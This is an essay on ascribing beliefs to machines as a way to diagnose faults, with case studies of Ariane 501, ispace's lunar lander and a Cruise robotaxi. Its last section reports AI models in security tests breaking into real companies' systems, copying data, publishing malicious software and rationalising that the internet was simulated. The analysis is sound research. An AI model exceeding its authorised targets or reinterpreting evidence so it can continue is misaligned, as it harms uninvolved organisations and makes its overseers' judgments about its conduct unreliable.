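A BDI program can also help diagnose the fault by explaining its actions. *Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour Through Dialogue* (Dennis and Oren, 2021) presents a method for this based on traces, which are step-by-step records of the program's beliefs, inputs, chosen plans and actions. The program has one trace, and the person has another that represents her view of what should have happened. Through dialogue, they try to find where the two traces diverge.

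The person first asks why the program did, or did not, perform an action at a given time. The program answers by naming the plan that led to the action. If she asks why it chose that plan, it lists the beliefs that triggered it. If she asks about one of those beliefs, it names either the percept that supplied the belief or an earlier plan that added it, and she can then ask about that plan. A line of questioning ends when it reaches a percept, or when she and the program discover that they disagree about which plans exist or which plan has priority.

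Dennis and Oren illustrate their programming language with a rover that has to collect a sample. If the rover is at its starting point, believes the terrain is safe and has a request for a sample, it drives to a waypoint, then drives to the sampling site and drills. The plan for the first drive adds the belief "at waypoint" and deletes "at start", and the plan for the second adds "at location". The program doesn't wait for a sensor to confirm either arrival.

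Now suppose the rover's wheels spin in loose sand and it never leaves the starting point. It still records both arrivals, and it drills in the wrong place. When an engineer asks why it drilled, the program reports that it believed it was at the location and had the goal of taking a sample. She asks where the belief about its location came from, and the program cites the plan for the second drive. That plan depended on the belief "at waypoint", which came from the plan for the first drive. She has traced the belief back to the start of the journey and found no sensor reading of an arrival. The fault is in the action model, which treats every attempt to drive as a success.

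The dialogue is less helpful with the delivery robot on the dusty morning. The robot would explain that it pushed because it was at a shut door, and that it believed this because of its map, wheel count and range reading. The wheel count and range reading are percepts, so the questions stop there. Both are accurate, and the explanation doesn't mention slipping. To find the fault, someone has to compare the robot's beliefs with the corridor.

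Dennis and Oren assume that when the program takes part in the dialogue, its trace is correct, so a disagreement reveals an error in the person's assumptions. This is reasonable if she wants to know what the program did. But if she expected the position entry to be 18.0 metres and finds that it was 20.0, she was wrong about the program even though she was right about the corridor. A person looking for a fault has to distinguish errors about the program from errors about its surroundings.

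The program's answers are at least a reliable record because they come from stored steps, whereas a language model's report of its reasoning is generated text. Dennis and Oren focused on the logic of the dialogue and left the wording of the answers to other researchers.

### False beliefs and bad reasoning

Dennett's method has trouble with the cases that matter here. One of his rules was to ascribe to a system all the truths that bear on its interests and that its experience has made available. Taken literally, this rule never leads us to ascribe a false belief. Stich (1981), in *Dennett on intentional systems*, doubted that the notion of an intentional system could support everything Dennett wanted to build on it. People often hold false beliefs and draw bad inferences, and everyday talk about beliefs allows for both, but Dennett's method starts from an agent that does neither.

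Dennett replied that each false belief needs a special history, made up mostly of true beliefs. The robot fits this well, since its false belief about its position came from a correct wheel count. To find such errors, an observer has to ask what information has reached the machine and what the machine would conclude from it, as well as what is true of its surroundings.

Bad reasoning is harder to deal with. Suppose the door is 20 metres from the depot, and a software update makes the robot compare distances as text instead of as numbers. In alphabetical order "3.0" comes after "20.0", because 3 comes after 2. Three metres from the depot, the robot concludes that it has passed the door and turns back. It has recorded both its own position and the door's correctly. An observer who assumes that the robot is rational will say that it believes it has gone too far. It is unclear whether the robot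 does believe this, since it also has the correct distance on record.

Dennett accepted that ascriptions of belief become uncertain when a system stops being rational, and that one must then turn to the design or physical stance. This may be unsatisfying as an account of what people believe, since someone who makes an arithmetic mistake surely still has beliefs about the numbers. It is less of a problem for finding faults, because the mismatch between the observer's ascription and the robot's stored entries directs the engineer to the code that uses those entries, where the bug is.

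Jago raised a further problem in *Belief and Bounded Rationality*. An observer who treats people as perfectly rational will predict that a student gets full marks in every logic exam, and that anyone who knows the axioms of a mathematical theory believes all its theorems. Dennett advised observers to start from perfect rationality and "revise downwards" as needed, but Jago replied that nobody had explained how to do this.

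He examined one possible measure of how far to revise, which grades people by how many layers of "every" and "some" they can handle in a sentence. The measure fails because it still credits everyone with every logical truth that doesn't contain those words. It also assigns each person a single level of ability, although a mathematician may follow a very long argument in her own field and miss a short one elsewhere.

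Jago instead has the observer start with only the beliefs that the agent's actions and statements reveal, together with what it has directly perceived. She then adds conclusions one inference at a time, and stops when she has enough to explain the behaviour. If δ is the number of inferences needed, the agent believes whatever it could reach in δ steps. For an artificial agent, Jago recommends using the program's actual inference rules.

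The robot's starting list contains 40 wheel turns, a door at 20.0 metres and a flat surface ahead. The robot first infers that it is at 20.0 metres, then that it is at the door. These two inferences are enough to explain the push, so δ is 2, and the observer need not suppose that the robot has inferred anything else.

The two methods lead to different diagnoses when the robot pushes at the bricked-up door after the builders have sent their message. A perfectly rational robot that had received the message would have concluded that it couldn't get in, so an observer who assumes perfect rationality will suspect that the message never arrived, and may test the radio needlessly. Using Jago's method, she would check the program's rules and find that none of them leads from "bricked up" to "cannot be opened". This diagnosis is better, but it requires her to know the rules, so she has already taken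 up part of the design stance.

### Why behaviour is not enough

The supervisor's tests eliminated three of her four explanations, but she had already excluded many others by assuming that the robot was rational. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone could never have justified that assumption. They wrote about machines that try to learn what people want by watching them, but their argument applies equally to a person trying to work out a robot's goals from its behaviour.

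They describe an agent with three mathematical objects. Its policy π gives the action it takes in every possible state. Its reward function *R* gives a number for each action in each state, according to how much the agent wants it. Its planner *p* turns a reward function into a policy, and includes all the agent's biases and errors, false beliefs among them. A planner and a reward function together explain the behaviour if

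*p*(*R*) = π.

For any policy π and any reward function, some planner makes this equation true, because there is always a planner that produces π whatever the reward function is. An observer can therefore credit the robot with any desires, provided that she also credits it with suitably strange reasoning. Further tests would not help, because this holds even if she already knows what the robot would do in every state.

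A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. They then describe three very simple explanations that fit any behaviour. Applied to the robot, they are:

- The robot wants nothing, and its planner produces this behaviour regardless.
- The robot wants to do exactly what it does at each moment, and does it.
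- The robot wants to avoid exactly what it does at each moment, and always chooses what it wants least.

Each of these is little longer than a description of the behaviour itself, so hardly any explanation can be shorter. Every sensible explanation also has an opposite that fits the same behaviour. Let −*p* be the planner that, given any reward function *R*, does what *p* would do given −*R*. Then −*p*(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = π. If the behaviour fits a robot that wants to enter the packing room and plans well, it also fits a robot that wants to stay out and plans as badly as possible, and the second description is only a couple of minus signs longer.

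These results depend on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation was the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible explanation of a human being is much more complicated than the absurd ones, but they do not prove this conjecture.

They conclude that an observer needs assumptions about what an agent is likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour, which they call normative assumptions. People must share such assumptions, because they often agree about one another's motives. The third step of the diagnostic procedure is one such assumption. McCarthy relied on another when he listed what makes an ascription of beliefs good. He wanted the beliefs to be few, consistent and responsive to new information, but also to make the machine's behaviour look fairly rational. The last requirement excludes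 the robot that plans as badly as possible, which simplicity could not exclude.

With a BDI agent, an engineer can check much of this assumption by reading the planner. Nothing in the delivery robot's code picks the worst option. She can also delete the delivery goal and see whether the robot still pushes. If it stops, the explanation that it wants nothing is wrong.

The design also determines whether the behaviour is a fault. Pushing at a wall is a failure for a robot built to deliver parcels, but the same movements would be a success for a machine built to test plaster. But knowing the design helps an engineer only if it matches the program that is actually running. An engineer who inspected the version before the update would not have found the fault in the robot that compared distances as text.

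### A formal version of the stance

Different combinations of beliefs and desires can also explain the same behaviour, even if the agent is perfectly rational. The robot may want to enter a room and believe there is a door in front of it, or it may want to push a wall and believe there is a wall. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) gives a mathematical framework, inspired by Dennett, in which this trade-off between beliefs and desires is exact.

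The observer starts with the system's policy, meaning how the system would respond to any sequence of inputs. She then imagines an environment ε that receives the system's actions and returns sensor values. At each step, ε also produces a success signal that the system cannot see. She may ascribe ε to the system if the policy is optimal for ε, meaning that no other policy has a greater chance of achieving success at least once.

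The imagined environment represents the system's beliefs, and the success signal represents its goal. The definition doesn't refer to the real surroundings, so the system can be optimal for an environment that doesn't exist. In this framework, such a system is an agent with false beliefs.

McGregor and colleagues treat the environment and the success signal as a single object because an observer cannot easily separate them. When she considers a different goal, she usually has to consider a different environment too. This is why the supervisor had to include a desire in her list of candidate beliefs.

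They also show that every system has at least one such interpretation, though it may be trivial. For example, if an interpretation assumes that nothing the robot does affects its chance of success, every policy is optimal, including pushing at a wall. That interpretation fits any behaviour and so predicts nothing. To be useful, an interpretation must also exclude other behaviour. McGregor and colleagues prove that some interpretation picks out a system uniquely if and only if the system is deterministic, meaning that it always responds in the same way to the same history. If the delivery robot is deterministic, some combination of beliefs and goal therefore predicts everything it will do, although other combinations will also fit while ruling out less.

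In their account, the observer can update the ascribed beliefs after each step by applying the ordinary rules of probability to the system's action and its new sensor reading, but she must also suppose that the system has not yet succeeded. Success has to happen only once, so if it has already happened, nothing the system does now makes any difference. Its policy therefore needs to be good only for the cases where it hasn't yet succeeded.

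Suppose the robot's goal is just to get a door open, and it pushes again after the door has opened. The repeated push is weak evidence that a faulty sensor registered the door as still shut. In this framework, a robot with no information about whether the door is open could also push again, because another push has no downside and might help.

The rule for updating beliefs holds for agents with unlimited memory and computing power. McGregor and colleagues show that it can fail for agents with limits, such as a small memory. An interpretation that fitted such a robot before a test may have no updated version that fits it afterwards, in which case the supervisor would have to work out the robot's beliefs again from the beginning.

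## What went wrong in a rocket, a lunar lander and a robotaxi?

The first Ariane 5 rocket, the first lunar lander of the Japanese company ispace, and a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, all failed while acting on false information about their surroundings. None of them was a BDI agent, but each kept an estimate of its own situation, such as its altitude or the direction it was pointing, and we ascribe beliefs to it on that basis. Investigators published what the sensors had measured and how the software had used the measurements, so we can compare each ascribed belief with the facts.

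### Ariane 5 flight 501

Ariane 5 first flew on 4 June 1996, from Kourou in French Guiana, and exploded about 40 seconds after the flight sequence began. This account of the failure follows *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), by the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, an independent panel that the European Space Agency and the French space agency CNES appointed.

The rocket steered by swivelling its nozzles. Two inertial reference units, each with its own gyroscopes, accelerometers and computer, measured which way the rocket was pointing and how it was moving. If the active unit failed, the main computer would switch to the backup. The two units had identical hardware and software, and the software came almost unchanged from the older Ariane 4.

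Part of that software aligned a unit before launch by working out which way was down and which was north. This took 45 minutes or more. On Ariane 4, the alignment function kept running for 50 seconds after the unit entered flight mode, so that the launch team could restart a countdown stopped in its last few seconds without aligning the unit again. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need the feature, but the project kept it so that the two rockets would share the same software. The function therefore ran until about 40 seconds into the flight, although its results were meaningless after lift-off.

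One of those results, the horizontal bias, depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity. The program stored the bias as a 64-bit floating-point number, then converted it to a 16-bit signed integer, which can't exceed 32,767. On Ariane 4 the bias stayed safely below that limit for as long as the function ran, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast.

| Seconds after the command to ignite the main engine | Event |
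|---|---|
| −3 | The inertial units enter flight mode, and the 50 seconds of continued alignment begin. |
| about 7 | The rocket lifts off. |
| 36.7 | The horizontal bias exceeds the limit in the backup unit, which shuts down. |
| about 36.75 | The active unit shuts down for the same reason and sends diagnostic data to the main computer. |
| about 37 to 39 | The main computer swivels the nozzles of the boosters, and then of the main engine, as far as they will go. |
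| about 39 | The rocket is flying at more than 20 degrees to the airflow. It breaks up, which triggers its self-destruct system. |

The main computer read the diagnostic data as flight data. Anyone watching the nozzles could have said that the computer believed the rocket had turned sharply off course. In fact, the rocket was flying normally until the computer began correcting its course. The large correction was sensible given that belief, because a rocket that had turned that far would need one.

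The sensors were working, but the software between them and the main computer had failed. Its designers had found seven variables that might cause an error during conversion and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected, including the horizontal bias, to keep the computer's workload below 80% of its capacity. They reasoned that these three either had physical limits or were well within a safe range, but for the horizontal bias this was true only on Ariane 4. The board found no evidence that anyone had checked the unprotected variables against trajectory data, and the project's partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the units' specification.

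The unprotected conversion destroyed the rocket because the specification required a unit to shut down its processor after any software error. The board traced this rule to a habit in the Ariane programme of planning only for random hardware faults. A random fault will probably affect only one unit, so it makes sense to shut that unit down and switch to the backup. But a design error affects both, just as dust on the floor affects both of the delivery robot's wheel counters. The rule therefore shut down two working units within a twentieth of a second.

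A test could have revealed the problem. Engineers had simulated many complete flights, but with software models in place of the real inertial units. They had planned to include the real units but decided against it in 1992, partly because they considered the units already proven. After the crash, investigators ran the units' software with the actual trajectory of flight 501, and it failed in the same way.

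The main computer had accepted data that it should have rejected. But a check that rejects any reading too far from what a program expects can also cause a failure, and one led to the crash of ispace's lander.

### HAKUTO-R Mission 1

The lander began its descent from about 100 kilometres above the Moon at 00:40 Japanese time on 26 April 2023. According to ispace (2023), everything went as expected until about 01:43, the scheduled time of landing. By the end of the planned sequence, the lander was upright and moving at less than one metre per second, as intended. However, it estimated its altitude as zero when it was still about five kilometres above the surface.

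The lander calculated its altitude from an inertial unit and measured its distance from the ground with a laser rangefinder, the trade publication SpaceNews reported from the company's briefing. The two figures agreed until the lander flew over the rim of Atlas crater, where the ground dropped by about three kilometres and the rangefinder's reading rose by the same amount.

The software had a filter for such disagreements. If *z* is the measured altitude, *h* the estimated altitude and *d* the largest difference the designers allowed, the filter rejects the measurement when

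|*z* − *h*| > *d*.

The jump at the rim exceeded this limit, so the software treated the rangefinder as faulty and blocked its readings from then on, although they were correct. The height of the rim accounts for only about three of the five kilometres, and ispace's announcement does not explain the rest. The estimate may have drifted further once the rangefinder could no longer correct it.

Ryo Ujiie, ispace's chief technology officer, told reporters that the filter was deliberate, "to make our control system more robust against a sensor hardware failure". Whether that is a good policy depends on the terrain. Over a flat plain, the ground never drops by three kilometres, so a jump of that size in the reading almost certainly means the rangefinder has failed. But on a route that crosses a deep crater's rim, every working rangefinder will show the jump. If a rangefinder fails on, say, one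 descent in 100, a jump at the rim comes from a working instrument at least 99 times out of 100.

ispace had originally planned to land on a plain. Its first choice was Lacus Somniorum, a stretch of old lava with few craters, and it changed the site after completing its critical design review in February 2021. Ujiie said that the company made the change to get the most benefit from the mission for itself and its customers. Mehta, in *Moon Monday #129*, reports that ispace had tested the landing on the plain extensively but chose the Atlas site only a month before the launch in December 2022. ispace's own announcement gives no date for the change. It does say that the simulations, though numerous, hadn't adequately covered the terrain on the new route.

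We would ascribe to the lander the false belief that it had reached the surface. The failed assumption was that a large gap between the measured and estimated altitudes meant a broken instrument. The lander discarded true readings because they contradicted a false estimate. This was a failure of the sensor link, and it shows the limits of belief revision in practice.

A slow descent is sensible for a lander about to touch down, but the longer this one went without contact, the more evidence it had that its estimate was wrong. At one metre per second, it would have covered an error of 100 metres in under two minutes. The real error of five kilometres would have taken about 83 minutes to cover, and the lander didn't have enough fuel. It kept descending slowly, like the robot that keeps pushing at the bricked-up door, until its engines stopped. It then fell and hit the ground at more than 100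 metres per second. At some point during the slow descent, too little fuel remained for any soft landing, and from then on the lander had what we would call an impossible intention.

The filter guarded against a real risk. ispace lost its second lander, Resilience, in June 2025, and Payload, a space-industry news outlet, reported that the laser rangefinder was probably to blame. The lander lost contact 193 metres above the surface while still travelling at 42 metres per second. *Private Japanese moon lander crashed due to laser errors, ispace says* reports that the company did not know what had caused the rangefinder's problem, but that the ground may have reflected the laser unexpectedly. The 2023 lander would have been safer if it had relied more on its rangefinder, but a designer would have had to consider how reliable the 2025 lander's rangefinder was before applying that lesson to it.

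### The Cruise collision

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a pedestrian in San Francisco crossed a street against the signal and stopped in front of a human-driven Nissan. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of an empty Cruise robotaxi in the next lane. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (six metres).

Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes and published the results with many passages blacked out (Cruise, 2024). A centre at Stanford Law School criticised the heavy redaction and noted that Exponent was known for working with defendants (Stanford CIS, 2024). Koopman (2024) analysed the same material independently in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*. He relied largely on Exponent's measurements but was more critical of the car's design.

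The robotaxi had tracked the pedestrian for more than half a minute, but the tracking became intermittent after the Nissan hit her. She landed in the robotaxi's lane 0.78 seconds before it reached her. It no longer had a reliable track of a pedestrian, but it detected something in the space ahead and sent a brake command 0.25 seconds before impact. It was still travelling at 18.6 miles per hour (30 km/h) when it hit her.

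Next, the car's collision software used the positions of tracked objects just before the impact to work out which side of the car had been hit. The pedestrian was so close to the front of the car that its lidars, which measure distances with laser pulses, could detect only her raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact.

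Because the software recorded a side impact instead of a frontal one, the car did not make an emergency stop. Its instructions after a side impact were to stop in the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but its map had the edge of the lane wrong, so the software did not accept the position as a place to stop. The car came to a halt 1.78 seconds after the impact and started moving again 0.05 seconds later.

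This behaviour would be sensible if the car falsely believed that something had hit its side and that it had not yet reached an acceptable place to stop. Exponent considered the first belief the root cause of the dragging and the second a contributing factor. After the impact, the software needed the pedestrian's location, but the location it had was wrong. Its difficulty in recognising her did not affect what the car did then, because its collision rules treated everything except a vehicle as if it might be a person.

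The sensor link failed because the designers assumed that the objects tracked just before an impact would show where the car had been hit. The action-model link also failed, because Cruise designed the pullover to take a car out of traffic after certain incidents, which makes it safer only if nobody is trapped underneath. The software did not establish that nobody was there before the car moved. An onlooker might say that the car believed nobody was underneath, but it need not have had an entry for that belief, just as the delivery robot has no entry for the fact that doors open when pushed.

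Pulling over was reasonable if we count only the two conclusions above as the car's beliefs, but not if we also count everything its sensors had recorded. Koopman argues that the car should have waited for approval from Cruise's remote staff before moving, because it had recently recorded a pedestrian who had probably been hit nearby and had then disappeared from its tracking. A camera on its left side also showed the pedestrian's legs from the moment of impact until the car stopped for the last time, and the software briefly detected them without identifying them. Exponent acknowledged that an attentive human driver would have realised that there had been an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

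The car finally stopped because of another mistaken diagnosis. The pedestrian's body was resisting the car's motion, which made a wheel spin 3.8 seconds after the impact. By 5.8 seconds, the mismatch between the wheels had put the car into a degraded state, which Cruise intended for malfunctions, and it came to rest three seconds later. Exponent found no evidence that any hardware had failed. Stopping may have prevented a much longer drag, since Koopman notes that the pullover could have continued for up to 100 feet (30 metres).

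Exponent and Koopman disagree about the car's first impact with the pedestrian. Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided her completely only by braking no later than the moment she landed in its lane, and concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman argues that the car should have recognised the danger earlier. 4.8 seconds before the car hit her, its predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian were consistent with the two colliding, but the software checked only whether either path would cross the car's own. In this part of the accident, the car's problem was not a false belief but the lack of a belief that the Nissan might hit the pedestrian.

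Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to update their software. The US road-safety regulator NHTSA described the defect as a collision detection subsystem that might wrongly make a car pull over after a crash. NHTSA (2025) later closed its investigation based on this recall.

### Beliefs or engineering terms?

| | Ariane 501 | HAKUTO-R Mission 1 | Cruise robotaxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascribed belief | The rocket has turned sharply off course. | The lander is at the surface. | Something has hit the side of the car, and the car is not yet in an acceptable place to stop. |
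| Truth | The rocket was on course. | The lander was about 5 km above the surface. | The car had hit a pedestrian head-on, she was underneath it, and it was already in the outermost lane. |
| Failed assumption | The horizontal bias fits into 16 bits, and a fault in one unit will not affect the other. | A large gap between measured and estimated altitude means a faulty sensor. | Tracked objects show where the car was hit, the map is correct, and pulling over makes the car safer. |
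| Broken link | Sensor link, between the inertial units and the main computer | Sensor link, at the filter | Sensor link, in locating the impact, and action-model link, in the decision to pull over |
| Was the action sensible given the belief? | Yes | Yes at first, but less so as time passed without a touchdown | Yes given the two beliefs, but not given everything the sensors had recorded |

The investigators found no broken sensor or effector behind any of these accidents, so taking the physical stance and looking for a failed part would not have explained them. The ascribed beliefs briefly explain why working machines behaved so strangely. But there is a good case for describing all three accidents in engineering terms alone.

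Engineering terms are more precise than talk of beliefs. An engineer who hears that Ariane's main computer believed the rocket had turned doesn't learn that a number in another computer was too large for its format. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board recommended switching off the alignment function after lift-off, never letting a sensor stop sending its best available data, and identifying every implicit assumption in the flight software about the values it would receive. None of these recommendations refers to beliefs. McCarthy thought ascribing beliefs to a machine was most useful when people knew little about its structure, but the Ariane investigators had the source code and the recovered memory of both inertial units.

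Engineers also have their own terms for the same ideas. Koopman writes of a car's "world model" where a philosopher might write of its beliefs. When a system falls short even though all its parts work as designed, he calls this a "functional insufficiency", which describes much of what happens outside a design range. He does say that the car behaved as if it had "forgotten" the pedestrian, but he could instead call this a loss of tracking.

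It can also be unclear which part of a machine has the belief. Ariane's alignment function was designed for a rocket standing on the launch pad, so during the flight it treated the rocket's real movements as sensor errors. At the moment of failure, an observer could have said that the inertial units believed the rocket was standing still and that the main computer believed it was turning. It is not obvious what the rocket as a whole believed. Similarly, one part of the Cruise car's software briefly detected the pedestrian's legs while another had recorded an object at the car's side. An engineer can report what each part recorded without combining the records into a single belief.

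An observer who knows how an accident ended can also choose a belief to fit it. The diagnostic procedure used on the delivery robot guards against this by testing rival explanations, but nobody could repeat the lander's descent with a different belief in its computer. Investigators did rerun Ariane's software, and that test concerned a numerical limit they could state exactly.

A defender of belief ascription could reply that ascribing beliefs separates whether the machine had the facts right from whether it responded sensibly to them. The distinction matters for the Cruise car, because better detection of the impact would not by itself correct a rule that let the car move before anyone had checked underneath. But engineers can ask whether a response suits a particular sensor classification, and Koopman did so without ascribing beliefs.

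Finally, talk of a machine's beliefs can draw attention away from the people who designed it. Saying that the lander crashed because it thought it had landed leaves out ispace's decision to change the landing site after the design review. Another company, Draper, had developed the lander's software, but ispace accepted the blame because the failure stemmed from the requirements it had given Draper.

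## What happened when language-model agents misread their situation?

A language-model agent can get a false belief from a sentence of English, whereas the computers in the rocket, the lander and the robotaxi got theirs from sensors, maps and faulty software. The agent is a program built around a language model, which learns to produce text by training on large amounts of it. The model reads its instructions, writes out some reasoning, chooses an action such as running a command, reads the result, and repeats. The opening instructions, called the prompt, usually describe the agent's situation.

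In 2026 Anthropic reported that versions of its model Claude had broken into real organisations' computers during security tests, after Anthropic staff had wrongly told the models they had no internet access. A year earlier, a version of Claude running a small shop promised to deliver goods in person, although its prompt correctly described it as a digital agent. None of these agents had a belief base that an engineer could print out, so the beliefs in this section are ascribed to them. Whether language models have beliefs in any fuller sense is a separate question.

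### A simulation with a live internet connection

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, a common way to test hacking skills. As Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains, the model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into another machine on the network to find a hidden piece of information, the flag. It may use any method. Anthropic runs these exercises before it releases a model to learn what the model can do, so it turns off the filters that would normally block hacking, but the models keep their safety training.

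In every exercise, Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but did not tell it which systems it was allowed to attack. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment, the machines did have internet access. An agent on a sealed network can safely assume that anything it can reach is part of the exercise, but here that assumption covered every poorly protected computer on the internet. A target that looked real was not clear evidence of a mistake, because designers of these exercises often include realistic details.

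Anthropic started looking for such cases after its competitor OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 30 July Anthropic reported that it had reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude had broken into real systems belonging to three organisations. Claude had not needed to break out first, because it already had access to the internet. Anthropic had managed to contact two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusions.

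Four of the six runs involved Claude Opus 4.7 and the same victim. The model could not get the flag from its fictional target, then found a real company with almost the same name. It broke in and copied user data, and in at least one run it deleted an account. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, expecting its fictional target to install it. Fifteen real systems ran the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes the third model as a research model not intended for general release. It lost contact with its target, searched for other targets, and broke into an unrelated company's system.

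### Testing the explanations

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, examined these three incidents in more depth. One of its methods resembles the supervisor's tests on the delivery robot. Researchers cut the record of a run at a chosen point, edited what the model had just seen or written, and had the model continue from there many times. If a particular belief caused an attack, evidence against that belief should have stopped the attack.

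| Model | Edit to the record | What the model did next |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | None | Acted against the real company in about 69% of replays |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company was an established business | Acted against it in about 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the company's system forbidding access | Acted against it in about 23%, almost always only by reading data |
| Opus 4.7 | A message from the operator forbidding access | Left it alone in every replay |
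| Mythos 5 | Evidence that the internet was real | Acted outside the test environment in about 45%, much the same as without the edit |
| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that it was dealing with a live machine on the public internet | Never published the package by the original route, but looked for a simulated way to do so in 22% |
| Research model | None | Backed off within ten actions in 5.5% |
| Research model | A fictitious name in place of the real company's | Never backed off |
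| Research model | A statement in its own reasoning that the situation was real | Backed off every time |

The percentages are not comparable between models, because the researchers counted different actions from different starting points. Such an edit is also less clean than changing one entry in a BDI agent's database, because the rest of the record stays as it was, including any harmful steps the model has already taken. Anthropic warned that a model may continue in the same way.

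### Opus 4.7 and permission

When researchers interrupted the run to ask, Opus 4.7 identified the company as real in 89% of its answers. But in 75% of its answers to another question, it said that it was authorised to access the company's system. When asked what the system was, it answered that a real company had most likely made an arrangement with the organisers, because the site was reachable from the exercise network and the name matched.

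Open Magazine's *CLAUDE FOUND THE INTERNET* described the general danger as an agent mistaking ability for permission, which fits this case well. It also fits the replays, where signs that access was forbidden made a large difference, while further proof that the company was real made none because the model already accepted that. A false belief about permission therefore explains much of what Opus 4.7 did.

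This misreading doesn't explain why Opus 4.7 failed to check. In the replays, its reasoning raised the question of who owned the system or whether it had permission only 1.5% of the time. When researchers asked who had authorised the attack, and whether that covered a real company's live system, it answered every time that it had no such permission. The questions contained no new facts about the company, so the model could have worked out the answer before it attacked. We therefore also need to suppose that it gave too little weight to the harm it might do. Anthropic calls this recklessness, a tendency to keep trying to solve a task even when this could lead to harm.

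### Mythos 5 and the simulation

Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and unacceptable. It then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated. According to Anthropic, its reasons were that it didn't recognise the authorities that had issued the security certificates on its connections, and that the computers' clocks showed the year as 2026. The certificates were genuine and the year was correct.

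From then on, Mythos 5 interpreted almost everything as part of the simulation. It needed an account to publish the package, and an email address to get the account. It thought the email address required a phone number, so it spent hundreds of actions looking for a number and for money to pay for one, which few exercises would require. When security companies' scanners installed the package, it thought they were scripted characters. Unlike the ispace lander, which rejected readings that contradicted its altitude estimate, Mythos 5 accepted evidence that contradicted its belief but reinterpreted it to fit.

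Anthropic tested whether the model could have recognised the evidence by showing each result from the run to separate copies of Mythos 5, without the rest of the record. These copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems, whereas the model had clearly labelled the evidence as real in about 1% of its actions during the run. The comparison probably exaggerates the bias, because the copies had not read the operator's statement that there was no internet access. An agent that has read such a statement has some reason to interpret ambiguous signs differently, but it should also become less sure of the statement as contrary signs accumulate. Mythos 5 became more sure. It acknowledged that it might be affecting real systems in up to 88% of its answers soon after it settled on its plan, but in almost none by the time it published the package.

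The replays make it doubtful that this belief was the whole cause. When Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan and was given evidence that the internet was real, it wrote that the internet might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%. But it acted outside the test environment just as often. This suggests that the belief had as little influence as the delivery robot's "dusty floor" entry, which none of the robot's plans use.

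The evidence of a real internet may have changed what Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning more than it changed its conclusion. Researchers also asked the model at the end of these replays whether its actions might affect real people or systems. It acknowledged that they might in 10% of its answers without the edit and in only 17% with the evidence, a difference small enough to be chance. The unambiguous statement about a live machine, however, did stop it from publishing the package by the original route.

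If both results are right, Mythos 5 would stop when it was certain that it was attacking a real system, but treated any doubt as a reason to continue. That is a fault in the limits on its behavior, even if it sincerely believed the system wasn't real. At one point researchers asked how likely it was that its target was real, and it answered 5%. When they asked why it was continuing, it lowered the figure to 1 or 2%. It also argued that its next step, registering an account, was harmless in itself. This was true, but the account was for publishing malicious software. A demolition crew that thinks there is a 5% chance that someone is inside a building should not blow it up, and should not lower its estimate because someone asks about it.

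Two findings suggest that Mythos 5 may have known all along that the machine was live. It acknowledged possible harm in 27% of cases when researchers told it that its answer would be private, compared with 13% otherwise. Researchers also used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into English. At 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 referred to a simulation, the translation suggested that it was dealing with something real. But the tool sometimes makes things up, and Anthropic treats this evidence as weak. Anthropic also found no sign that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. Telling Mythos 5 plainly that the machine was live had an effect, which also counts against full knowledge, since a model that already knew this would have learned nothing from being told.

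Momentum may be part of the explanation. When researchers reminded Mythos 5 to interact only with systems named in its task, it stopped immediately in 90% of replays. When they placed the same reminder three turns earlier, it stopped in only 40%. The model could still read the reminder and nothing had contradicted it, but the model had since taken a few more steps towards its goal.

### Two models with no flag to find

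The research model's intention became impossible partway through its run, when the test environment automatically shut down the target machine after 24 hours and left the model with nowhere to retrieve the flag from. Its goal now referred to something that didn't exist, like the delivery robot's instruction to open a door that builders had removed.

While looking for its target, the model reached the internet. Unlike Mythos 5, it spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, but it wrongly concluded that it was in a sealed replica of the entire internet. It judged 31% of the evidence from these tests to be signs of a real system, while a separate copy judged 66% of it that way. When researchers replayed this stage, the model reached the same conclusion three times out of four. In the original run, it then mistook neighbouring machines for other competitors' targets and broke into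 one. Eventually it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of bounds and stopped.

A false belief explains more of this case than of the other two. The model attacked while it thought its targets were part of the exercise, and it stopped when it no longer thought so. But luck played a large part in its stopping. In replays from the same point in the record, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. Anthropic notes that the model could still have been likely to stop eventually if each decision was fairly independent of the one before. For example, if it had a separate 5.5% chance of stopping in each further stretch of ten actions, its chance of stopping within 100 actions would be 1 − 0.945¹⁰, or about 43%. If the decisions were closely linked, it might have gone on indefinitely.

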